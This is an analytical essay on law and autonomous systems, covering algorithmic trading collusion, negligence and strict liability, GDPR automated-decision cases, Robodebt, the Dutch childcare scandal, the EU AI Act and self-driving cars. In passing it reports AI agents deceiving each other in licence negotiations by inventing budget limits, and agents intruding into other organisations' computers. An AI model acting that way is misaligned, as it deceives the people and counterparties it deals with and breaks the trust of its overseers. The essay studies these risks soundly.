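Two programs trade one asset in a simulated market. At the start of each round, each program receives the asset's true value, along with the value and price from the previous round, and chooses how much to buy or sell. It has no other information, and the two programs cannot observe each other's orders or communicate. Some of the other simulated traders place random orders, while others respond to the price without knowing the true value. A dealer sets the price after receiving the total of the programs' orders and the random ones.

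A simplified example shows why the two programs would gain by holding back. Suppose the asset trades at $100 but is worth $102, and each unit bought raises the price by one cent. If both programs buy 50 units, the price rises to $101 and each earns $50, which gives them the highest possible combined profit. But if one buys 75 while the other still buys 50, the price reaches $101.25, and the first earns $56.25 while the second earns $37.50. If both compete this way, each ends up buying about 67 units and earning about $44. Dou and colleagues score the programs' profits from 0 for full competition (about $44 each here) to 1 for a perfect cartel ($50 each). Average earnings of about $47 would score roughly a half.

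The programs used Q-learning, one of the simplest methods of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table of estimates of how profitable every possible order would be in every situation. With the researchers' settings, the table held 46,500 estimates, covering 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes. After each round, the program updated its estimate for the order it had just placed, moving it 1 per cent of the way towards the value calculated from the latest result. It usually chose the order with the highest estimate but sometimes picked one at random, less often as training went on. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped only when the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million consecutive rounds, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

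Across a wide range of market conditions, the programs settled on orders that earned them more than they would have earned under competition, and they did so in two different ways.

In markets with little random trading and many investors who ignored information about the asset's value, the programs learned to punish each other. If the last price was far from what cautious trading would have produced, both began to trade aggressively and earned less, which made cheating unprofitable. Economists had described this strategy for human cartels in the 1980s.

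In other markets, prices revealed too little for punishment to work, and the programs colluded through a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity." Suppose a bold order earns $60 on average but varies widely with luck, while a cautious one reliably earns $50. After a run of bad luck, the program's estimate for the bold order falls below $50. The program then stops placing that order, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. A run of good luck does no lasting damage, because the program keeps placing the order and later results correct the estimate. Over millions of rounds, the bold orders disappear, and both programs end up trading as cautiously as a cartel would.

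Either way, other investors lost out. Trading became more costly, and prices gave a less accurate picture of what the asset was worth.

The experiment supports Bathaee's main assumption. A lawful goal was enough to produce a harmful strategy, even in programs far simpler than the neural networks that concerned him. It gives less support to his worry about black boxes, because the researchers could explain the programs' behavior. They worked out in theory which strategies could last, changed the conditions and checked whether the programs responded as predicted. Somebody with access to a system can sometimes explain a strategy that nobody designed, though this is much easier with a table of 46,500 numbers than with a large neural network.

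Real markets also differ from the simulation. Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. They gave both programs the same learning method and settings, which makes collusion easier, though they say this is not strictly necessary. They expect firms to use similar systems in practice, because many will build on the same models.

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. The objection is legally sound, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the programs did nothing that competition law has traditionally treated as a violation. But it does not help the investors who received worse prices. It suggests that the gap may lie in what the law prohibits, because identifying the person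 behind each program achieves nothing if trading cautiously without an agreement is lawful.

The research makes it harder for firms to say that they could not have foreseen collusion between trading algorithms. Dou and colleagues report that the SEC had already warned about it. A fund that released a profit-seeking system in 1996 might honestly not have known that this could happen, but that would be hard to believe of a fund that released one in 2026.

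### The argument that there is no gap

Lawyers who reject the responsibility gap usually rely on this kind of general foresight. In *Hughes*, it was enough to foresee that a lamp might burn a child. By the same reasoning, a fund need not have foreseen the retweets if it could foresee that a system with profit as its only goal might make money by misleading other traders.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce broadly takes this view in its statement on AI harms, published on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Its exception for unforeseeable kinds of act must be fairly narrow. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the draft used "autonomous" partly to mean that the relationship between input and output is unpredictable. If unpredictability alone were a defence, the exception would cover every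 system in the statement.

*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the Taskforce's comparison of AI systems to children. An adult who carelessly leaves matches within a small child's reach usually can't escape liability for a resulting fire by saying that the child chose to start it. By this comparison, an AI system's limited autonomy should not break the chain of causation either.

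Mandagere also reports that a claim might fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict the manner of failure. This can be reconciled with *Hughes*, where the manner did not matter, if the two answer different questions. The kind of harm determines whether a careless defendant must pay for it, while the manner of failure bears on whether the defendant was careless at all, because people can't take precautions against something they have no reason to expect. With a learning system, the Taskforce expects courts to examine the training data and the testing, since nobody wrote the behaviour directly. It also expects them to ask whether using AI was reasonable at all, which is close to Bathaee's question about deployment.

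In a case like that of Selbst's doctor, the Taskforce says that a company that makes software for reading scans may owe a duty to patients if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The patient may also have a claim against the hospital, whose duty is non-delegable. An NHS trust that buys a diagnostic system can't avoid liability by blaming the supplier, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide.

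Investors in a fund would need to be owed a similar duty, but managing money is not among the Taskforce's examples, which are employers' duties to their staff, hospitals' duties to patients and dangerous work on roads. Investors also cannot rely on vicarious liability, which the Taskforce rules out for AI systems. They may have more recourse under American law. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) calls it plausible that courts could extend an employer's liability for its staff to AI agents acting on behalf of a designer or user.

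The Taskforce describes several ways a court could deal with the problem of proof. If a developer should have kept records of what went into its system and did not, the court may judge the claimant's evidence generously and the developer's critically. Besides the rule on material contribution, the Taskforce says a court might borrow from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), in which workers developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not identify which exposure was responsible, so the House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. A court might do the same where a system is so opaque that no one can know what would have happened without the breach.

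All of these rules require that somebody breached a duty. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, acknowledged to the Law Gazette that respondents to the consultation had asked about harm that follows a reasonable decision to use AI. Strict product liability does not help where pure software causes the harm, because the Consumer Protection Act does not cover it. Lavy thought the problem of causation more theoretical than real, since courts had dealt with hard cases before, and he stressed that in practice somebody has always decided to use the AI. But that decision need not have been careless, and the Law Commission's infant, injured by a robot that had passed every test, would still receive nothing in negligence.

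The Taskforce exists partly to promote the use of English law, so it has some reason to present that law as ready for AI. Its statement describes the law without saying what it should be, and acknowledges that no court appears to have applied negligence law to an AI failure so far.

According to an article by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq, a 2025 California statute, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

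### The Hand formula

When the kind of harm is foreseeable, a negligence claim still depends on what precautions the defendant should have taken. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge with nobody on board broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. He had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant there. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm without it, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

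*B* < *P* × *L*.

English judges weigh much the same factors, though seldom as a formula.

Suppose a fund's learning system might manipulate a share price and cost other people £20 million. An automatic limit on cancelled orders would prevent this but reduce the fund's profits by £40,000 a year. If the chance of manipulation is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is £200,000, and the fund is careless if it doesn't install the limit. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is £20,000, and the fund need not install it. The expected loss equals the lost profit when the chance is 0.2 per cent, or one year in 500.

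Nobody knows the true probability for a new learning system. If the fund's engineers ran it through 1,000 simulated years of trading and found no manipulation, they still couldn't confidently rule out a probability above the 0.2 per cent threshold. Even if the true chance were 0.3 per cent a year, the test would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. About 1,500 simulated years without manipulation would be enough, but only if the simulation resembled the real market. The results may no longer apply when rival firms change their own systems.

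A court can still reach sensible decisions in many cases. It can treat testing as a precaution in its own right, and find a fund careless for skipping a cheap test that would have revealed the problem. It also needs to know less about the probability of harm when the precaution is cheap. If the limit cost £1,000 a year, the fund should have installed it unless the chance of manipulation was below one in 20,000. Many of the failures at Knight Capital were similar, because simple checks would have been worth having on almost any estimate of the probability.

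The formula works less well for Bathaee's question about whether to deploy the system at all. The precaution is then to leave the system off, and the burden is everything the fund would have earned by using it. If that is £600,000 a year and manipulation would cause a £20 million loss, deployment is negligent under the formula only when the annual chance of manipulation exceeds 3 per cent. A fund that had taken all the cheaper precautions could impose a 2 per cent annual risk of that loss on strangers and owe them nothing when it happened. A court could count only the benefit to society, which may be much smaller than the fund's profit, but it would then have to estimate that benefit too.

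### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, a court does not need to know how probable the harm was. If a fund's system causes a £20 million loss, the fund pays for it, so the fund has to judge whether the system is worth running and which precautions are worth paying for. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) argues on these grounds for strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI. Otherwise, judges would have to set the required level of care for a technology that changes quickly and that developers understand better than judges do.

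An essay in Noema makes the related complaint that American negligence law holds developers liable only for leaving out well-established precautions that the claimant can prove would have prevented the harm. A developer that carried out the standard tests before release would probably escape liability for a scam that someone later ran with its model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

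Bathaee replies that strict liability improves behaviour only if the people who pay can predict the harm and so change the design or buy suitable insurance. Otherwise, they face damages that they can neither reduce nor budget for. Large companies may accept that risk, but new ones may stay out of the market, which would leave fewer companies in control of the technology.

A firm can do more without a prediction than the first part of this reply suggests. The fund can limit the size of its positions, run the system for fewer hours or keep it off Twitter, and the strangers who may lose money can do none of this. The point about new companies is more serious. A firm with assets of £2 million can't pay a £20 million claim, so strict liability would neither compensate the victims in full nor make the firm bear the whole risk. Compulsory insurance could deal with this, much as Karnow's registry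 would have done, but insurers also need a probability. If the probability of such a claim could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, a fair annual premium could be from £20,000 to £200,000.

Liability also affects whether companies look for problems. Under negligence, a developer that studies its system and finds a weakness makes any later harm more foreseeable, and so easier to sue over. Strict liability removes that disadvantage, since the developer pays either way. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* about the most advanced AI models, considers liability after the event inadequate by itself and in some respects "perverse", given how heavily society relies on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating those risks properly.

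Strict liability seems the better rule where a system can seriously harm strangers and nobody can estimate the risk, because it makes the party that chose to create the uncertainty bear it. Its supporters still have to say which systems it should cover and how the developer, deployer and user should share the damages. A negligence rule avoids both questions, but it leaves victims uncompensated when everyone was careful.

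### Intent and recklessness

None of this settles how the law should treat crimes and frauds that require intent. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that the Taskforce's statement deals only with "non-deliberate harm". Gervais and Nay argue that the difficulty is smaller than Bathaee believes, because courts have never been able to observe anyone's intent directly. Courts infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay see intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, and they think the useful question is when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The responsibility would still fall on a person or company.

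They propose five factors for deciding this: how far the system departed from its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it was, and where its owner deployed it. Bathaee's trading system would probably count as intentional on most of them. The factors are not yet law, and it is unclear how a court should weigh them against each other.

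Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments with AI agents. In the first, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. It succeeded most often when all the faults occurred together, apparently because small repairs were then useless and it had to start over with a new approach.

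In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached agreement. Although nobody had told them to, they regularly misled each other, for example by inventing limits on their budgets.

Persistence by itself is weak evidence of intent, since an agent with one clear task has little reason to take up another. The experiments also tested only a few behaviours under controlled conditions, and a coding agent designed them, ran them and first evaluated the results, with little human guidance. The experiments are more useful as evidence of what companies can now be expected to know, including that an agent negotiating on a company's behalf may lie.

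Gervais and Nay take this approach to criminal law. They ask whether the person who deployed the machine recklessly disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and they reject attributing guilt to the machine itself. Like Bathaee, they focus on the earlier decision to release the system rather than on the harmful act. As evidence about AI agents accumulates, including their intrusions into other organisations' computers in 2026, it becomes harder for a company to claim that it was unaware of the risk.

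Recklessness would be enough for some offences, such as the British crime of misleading investors, but not for spoofing. The American spoofing statute requires an intent to cancel the order, and someone who only risked a system placing sham orders did not have that intent. Bathaee would relax such tests to allow evidence of negligence, which he admits would mean rewriting a wide range of laws. The change would also expose people to punishment for carelessness under laws that legislators meant for deliberate wrongdoing.

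Even where recklessness is enough, a prosecutor must show that the defendant knew of a *substantial* risk. Almost everyone who deploys a learning system knows that it may do something unexpected. If that general knowledge were enough, nearly every deployment in a sensitive field would be reckless unless the benefits justified it. Otherwise, the prosecutor needs evidence of what the defendant knew about that particular system, and there may be very little if the company never tested it.

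## Decisions about people that must involve a person, 1978 to 2026

Some decisions about people can be unlawful because no person took part in them. In the European Union, this can be true of a computer's refusal of a loan, even if a careful bank manager would have refused the same loan. Claims for negligence or fraud, by contrast, require that somebody was harmed, so nobody has such a claim if a fund's program trades unwatched for a year and no one loses money.

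A regulator can punish this kind of breach without proving harm. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An applicant who wants compensation has to show some damage.

### Risk, morality and legitimacy

Chesterman argues that people object to autonomous machines for different reasons in different fields. With driverless cars the concern is risk: how many people the cars will hurt and who will pay. With weapons it is morality, because many people think a machine should never decide to kill. With decisions by public authorities it is legitimacy. A government has to get its decisions right, and it also has to reach them in a way that the people affected have reason to accept.

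One way to tell these objections apart is to imagine a much better machine. If driverless cars killed far fewer people than human drivers do, most of the objection to them would disappear. Someone who thinks only a person may decide to kill would still object to a perfectly accurate weapon. An accurate computer that decides benefit claims falls in between, because a claimant might accept its answer but still want reasons and a chance to reply. Chesterman also expects more of public bodies than of companies. In his example, a company may hire a man because his name is Jared, but a name should not affect anyone's right to a benefit.

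The American defence department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Supporters point out that many war crimes result from fatigue, fear or anger, which machines do not have. Opponents reply that whoever decides to kill should feel the weight of the choice and answer for it. In 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the prospect of machines deciding "morally repugnant". States have discussed limits at the UN since 2014, and Chesterman observed in 2019 that those most opposed to such weapons tended to be those least able to build them. Guterres has pressed for a binding treaty by 2026, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states decide by consensus, so one military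 power can block a ban. A group of government experts was due to report to that convention's review conference in November 2026.

### The case for letting a computer decide

Computers are fast and cheap. Chesterman cites an estimate that eBay's automated system resolves more than 60 million disputes a year. If a person took ten minutes over each one, eBay would need more than 5,000 full-time staff. Many of these disputes are over small sums, so without automation they might not be decided at all.

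Deterministic programs are also consistent, whereas two officials can reach different answers on the same application, and one official may be stricter late in the afternoon than in the morning. Chesterman accepts that programs can make better decisions than people, whose decisions are often arbitrary because of carelessness, corruption or limits on how much they can take in.

Consistency is much less attractive when a program is wrong, because it repeats the mistake in every case. Amazon used ten years of data to train a program to screen job applications, and shut it down after finding that it had learned to mark down women. But an investigator can test a program by changing one fact in an application and running it again, which nobody can do with a prejudiced manager. Automation probably makes such errors more widespread but easier to prove, if somebody has access to the program and a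 reason to look.

### From France's 1978 law to Article 22

France was the first country in Europe to legislate on automated decisions about people. Its data protection law of January 1978 barred public authorities and companies from basing a decision solely on automatic processing of data that described a person's profile or personality. The rule for courts was stricter, since a judge assessing someone's behaviour could not rely on such a profile at all. Portugal and Spain passed similar laws in the early 1990s, and in 1995 a directive extended the idea to the whole European Union.

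Two early arguments for the rule, according to Chesterman, were that people should be able to influence important decisions about themselves and that officials should not be able to give up their responsibility because a computer has already produced an answer.

The current rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The rule does not cover a fund's trading program, because the program makes decisions about shares rather than people.

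A solely automated decision is one in which no human takes a meaningful part. European data protection regulators explained in guidance adopted in 2018 that token involvement is not enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. If a clerk clicks "confirm" on every refusal, the decisions still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

There are three exceptions. A company can automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person or if the person has explicitly consented. National or EU law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

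Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A human may therefore become involved only after the computer has decided, and only if somebody asks. Chesterman thinks requiring human approval before every decision would be unrealistic, since it would outlaw many common practices. He also expects that such approval would soon become a formality.

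### When a credit score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. It bases each score on how people with similar characteristics have behaved.

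A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection regulator took no action, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

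Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, based solely on automated processing, that has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU found that SCHUFA's score met all three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The calculation was plainly automated. The effects were significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A score on which a lender "draws strongly" is therefore already a decision about the applicant, made by the agency that produces the score.

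SCHUFA had a reasonable argument that it had made no decision about OQ. It did not know what loan she wanted or on what terms, it refused nobody, and any bank was free to lend to her. The CJEU was more concerned about the consequences of accepting this argument. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it. An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the exceptions before it scores anyone. The contract exception is hard to apply, since the applicant's contract would be with the bank. The Wiesbaden court looked instead to a German statute on scoring but doubted that it was enough, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question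 to the Wiesbaden court.

A person at the last step makes little difference if the machine has already determined the outcome, as in ESMA's guidance on orders that a program fills in and a trader approves.

It is less clear how strongly a lender must rely on a score to be covered. A bank that rejects 98 of every 100 people with low scores is covered. If it rejects 60 after its staff have looked at each applicant's income and history, the score may be only one piece of evidence. The agency's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use its scores. It does not control this directly, but it could set conditions in its contracts.

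### What the agency has to explain

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. When she asked for the reasoning, she received information that suggested her credit was very good. The agency explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

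An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling thought the agency had already complied. Another court then asked an expert what a proper answer would contain. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given each fact about her, and other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

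*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, summarises a less technical standard. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. When Chesterman wrote in 2019, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The court has now confirmed that it does, because a person who does not know the reasons for a decision cannot contest it effectively.

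One suggestion was that an agency could tell a customer how different data would have changed the result. Suppose the pass mark is 600 and an applicant scores 570. The agency could tell her that she would have scored 610 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one, and that a higher income would have made no difference. It can find this out by rerunning the program with different data, even if it cannot see how the program works. But such tests can miss facts that matter only in combination, and they do not show whether using her address was fair.

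The words "actually applied" may cause difficulty for firms that use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model will produce reasons for refusing an application, but Reed and colleagues warn that these reasons, though plausible, have no necessary connection with how the model reached its answer. A firm that simply passed them on could not be confident that it had described the real procedure.

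A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that normally ruled out access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22 generally prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, allow most of these decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The prohibition still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, which require explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law together with a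 substantial public interest.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A British lender can now refuse ordinary loan applications by computer without showing that automation is necessary for a contract or that the applicant agreed to it. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

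An advantage of the British approach is that it openly allows what lenders already do. Under a prohibition, a company has a strong incentive to add a clerk who approves everything and then claim that a human decided. That incentive is weaker in Britain, but it remains because the British safeguards also apply only when no human takes a meaningful part in the decision. The disadvantage is that protection depends more on the person affected, since someone who does not understand a refusal, or has no time to dispute it, gets no human review.

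The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. In May 2026 the law firm Legance's *What’s at stake with the Digital Omnibus* described the GDPR part of the package as considerably more contested than the AI part. The campaign group Liberties opposes much of the package and cites the Dutch benefits scandal as a reason for caution about automated decisions.

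### A tax letter that was not a decision

Public bodies face a further problem because statutes often give powers to particular officials. In 2018 a British taxpayer, Peter Groves, challenged a penalty for filing late. The law required "an officer" to send him a notice to file a return, but his notice had come from a computer and had no name or signature. As Chesterman recounts, the tribunal read the law as requiring a decision by "a real 'flesh and blood' officer". Parliament responded in 2020 with a retrospective law that allows the tax authority to take such steps by computer.

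The Federal Court of Australia considered the opposite situation in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), where a taxpayer wanted to rely on a computer-generated letter that the government wanted to disown. Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. In December 2014 the Tax Office wrote to him agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid it, but the Tax Office later told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to cancel it. An official had entered details into a program that produced standard letters, and had not read the letter before it went out.

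Two of the three judges agreed with the Tax Office. They held that a decision normally has two parts, a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had never considered whether to cancel the interest, so there was no decision and Pintarich could not hold the Tax Office to the letter.

Judge Duncan Kerr dissented. He observed that government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, often without anyone considering the individual case, and he believed the legal meaning of "decision" had to change with the technology. He also thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if an authority could issue what looked like a decision and later renounce it by showing that no person had actually reached that conclusion.

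The majority's view is easier to defend on the facts than as a general rule. Parliament gave officials the power to cancel interest after considering certain matters, and it would be odd if an official could exercise that power by accident by choosing the wrong template. But the same reasoning could hurt people whose claims a computer refuses. Australian courts review decisions, and a refusal that involved no mental process might not count as one, which would leave the claimant with nothing to challenge. The result also contrasts with *State Farm*, where an insurer could not disown its computer's notice. One difference is that State Farm's staff knew the relevant facts, but the main one is that a private company can bind itself by its conduct, while an official has only the powers that a statute gives.

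Legislators can avoid the problem by attributing a computer's decision to a person. Australia's social security law treats such a decision as that of the official who heads the department, so the claimant has a decision to appeal against and the department has to defend it.

### Robodebt

That section matters because Australia's social security department ran the country's best-known automated scheme, known as Robodebt. From 2015 the department used it to look for people it had overpaid. Previously, when someone's tax records didn't match the income they had reported, staff would investigate, for example by asking employers for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. After the government automated the work in 2016, the system could send about 20,000 letters a week.

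The automated system left out most of the investigation. It took a person's income for the year, divided it equally among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Anyone who could not explain the difference received a debt. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed no benefits, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that she was overpaid by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$2,600 that she does not owe.

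Chesterman wrote in 2019 that around one in five recipients of debt notices had received them wrongly. In November of that year, the government conceded in court that an average alone could not prove a debt, because the law required the department to work out income fortnight by fortnight. After that concession, a debt based only on averaging had no lawful basis, even if the amount was correct.

According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

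No one avoided responsibility by arguing that the computer had made the decision. The government's main public defence had been that its letters only asked people to check their details, but this left people to disprove the debts themselves, often without payslips they had once had. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and traced it to choices by ministers and officials, some of whom had seen legal advice in 2014 that averaging was not permitted. In a sealed chapter, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, referred several people for possible further action.

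Robodebt would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done the averaging by hand, but removing the human check took away the step that would have exposed the bad rule and the practical limit on how many people it could reach. A clerk who had to obtain payslips would have seen that the student's earnings stopped in the middle of the year, and even careless clerks could not have sent 20,000 letters a week.

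### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Human review made little difference in the Netherlands. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a learning system to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no information about why the system had selected a particular family. An official who knows only that an application was scored as high-risk has little basis for checking the score, and good reason to keep looking for a fault.

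The consequences were severe because people applied an all-or-nothing rule. If parents had made even a small mistake, such as missing a signature or leaving part of the childcare fee unpaid, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until October 2019.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, the December 2020 report of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been affected, but the authorities now recognise more than 40,000 as victims. The government offered each of them at least €30,000. In 2021 the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

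People had decided these cases, since officials had reviewed the files and judges had heard the appeals. Article 22 might therefore not have helped the parents much. The score determined whom the officials investigated, and it would count as a decision in itself only if officials nearly always followed it. The parents needed officials who knew why the system had selected each parent and who were free to treat small mistakes as minor.

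### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the machine as well as the decision. Its strictest requirements for lawful systems apply to "high-risk" uses, which, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, include credit scoring, sorting job applications and marking exams. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output and notice when it behaves abnormally. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop it safely. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is. The developer can build the oversight measures into the system or specify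 them for the organisation that will use it. A separate article requires that organisation to assign competent people to oversee the system.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can remove this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

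Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, and it does not give a rejected applicant the right to speak to a person. A lender whose trained staff watch its scoring system and can stop it at any time could still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22, because nobody considers the individual applications, and it would then have to comply with both articles.

These requirements are not yet in force. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The European Commission now gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards that were not ready and to slow progress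 in setting up national authorities. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again. A system in use before the relevant date generally falls outside the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives companies a reason to introduce systems early and then avoid redesigning them.

Article 14 also addresses automation bias, but only requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of it. Awareness would not have helped the Dutch officials much, because they had no explanation to examine, and research on people who supervise machines suggests that even well-informed supervisors often miss errors. Reed and colleagues place responsibility on the organisation that uses the system to prevent this through training and procedures. A bank could, for example, add applications with known errors to the queue and count how many its staff catch.

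## Self-driving cars and what a human supervisor can do, 2016 to 2026

A person supervising an automated car may have only a few seconds to notice and correct a mistake, perhaps after hours in which the car made none. A bank, by comparison, can let a loan application wait until somebody has time to check it. Cars are therefore a hard test of whether keeping a person nominally in charge preserves human control.

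### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the six levels of driving automation that the car industry uses. The levels describe how the car and the person divide the work of driving.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving |
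| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road constantly and corrects the car |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing while the car is driving |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could drive | Nothing |

The main legal change comes between levels 2 and 3. Someone in a level 2 car may go for miles without touching the pedals, but is still the driver and must watch for whatever the car misses. At level 3 the car monitors the road, so it makes little sense to blame the person for failing to see a pedestrian. The person must respond to a request to take over, which takes time. Under a United Nations regulation that many countries apply, a level 3 car must normally wait at least ten seconds after such a request before it begins an emergency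 stop. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in that time.

A level 2 car does not have to warn the driver to take over. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's level 2 system, hit a lorry's trailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Federal investigators attributed the crash partly to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the car.

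A car's automation level depends on what its maker designed it to do, and the job of the person inside can differ from that design. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, classifies the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as level 3. Uber meant the car to drive itself completely along mapped routes, which is closer to level 4. But the company told its backup drivers to watch the road at all times and intervene in emergencies, as level 2 requires.

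### The Tempe crash

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, which had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what happened almost second by second.

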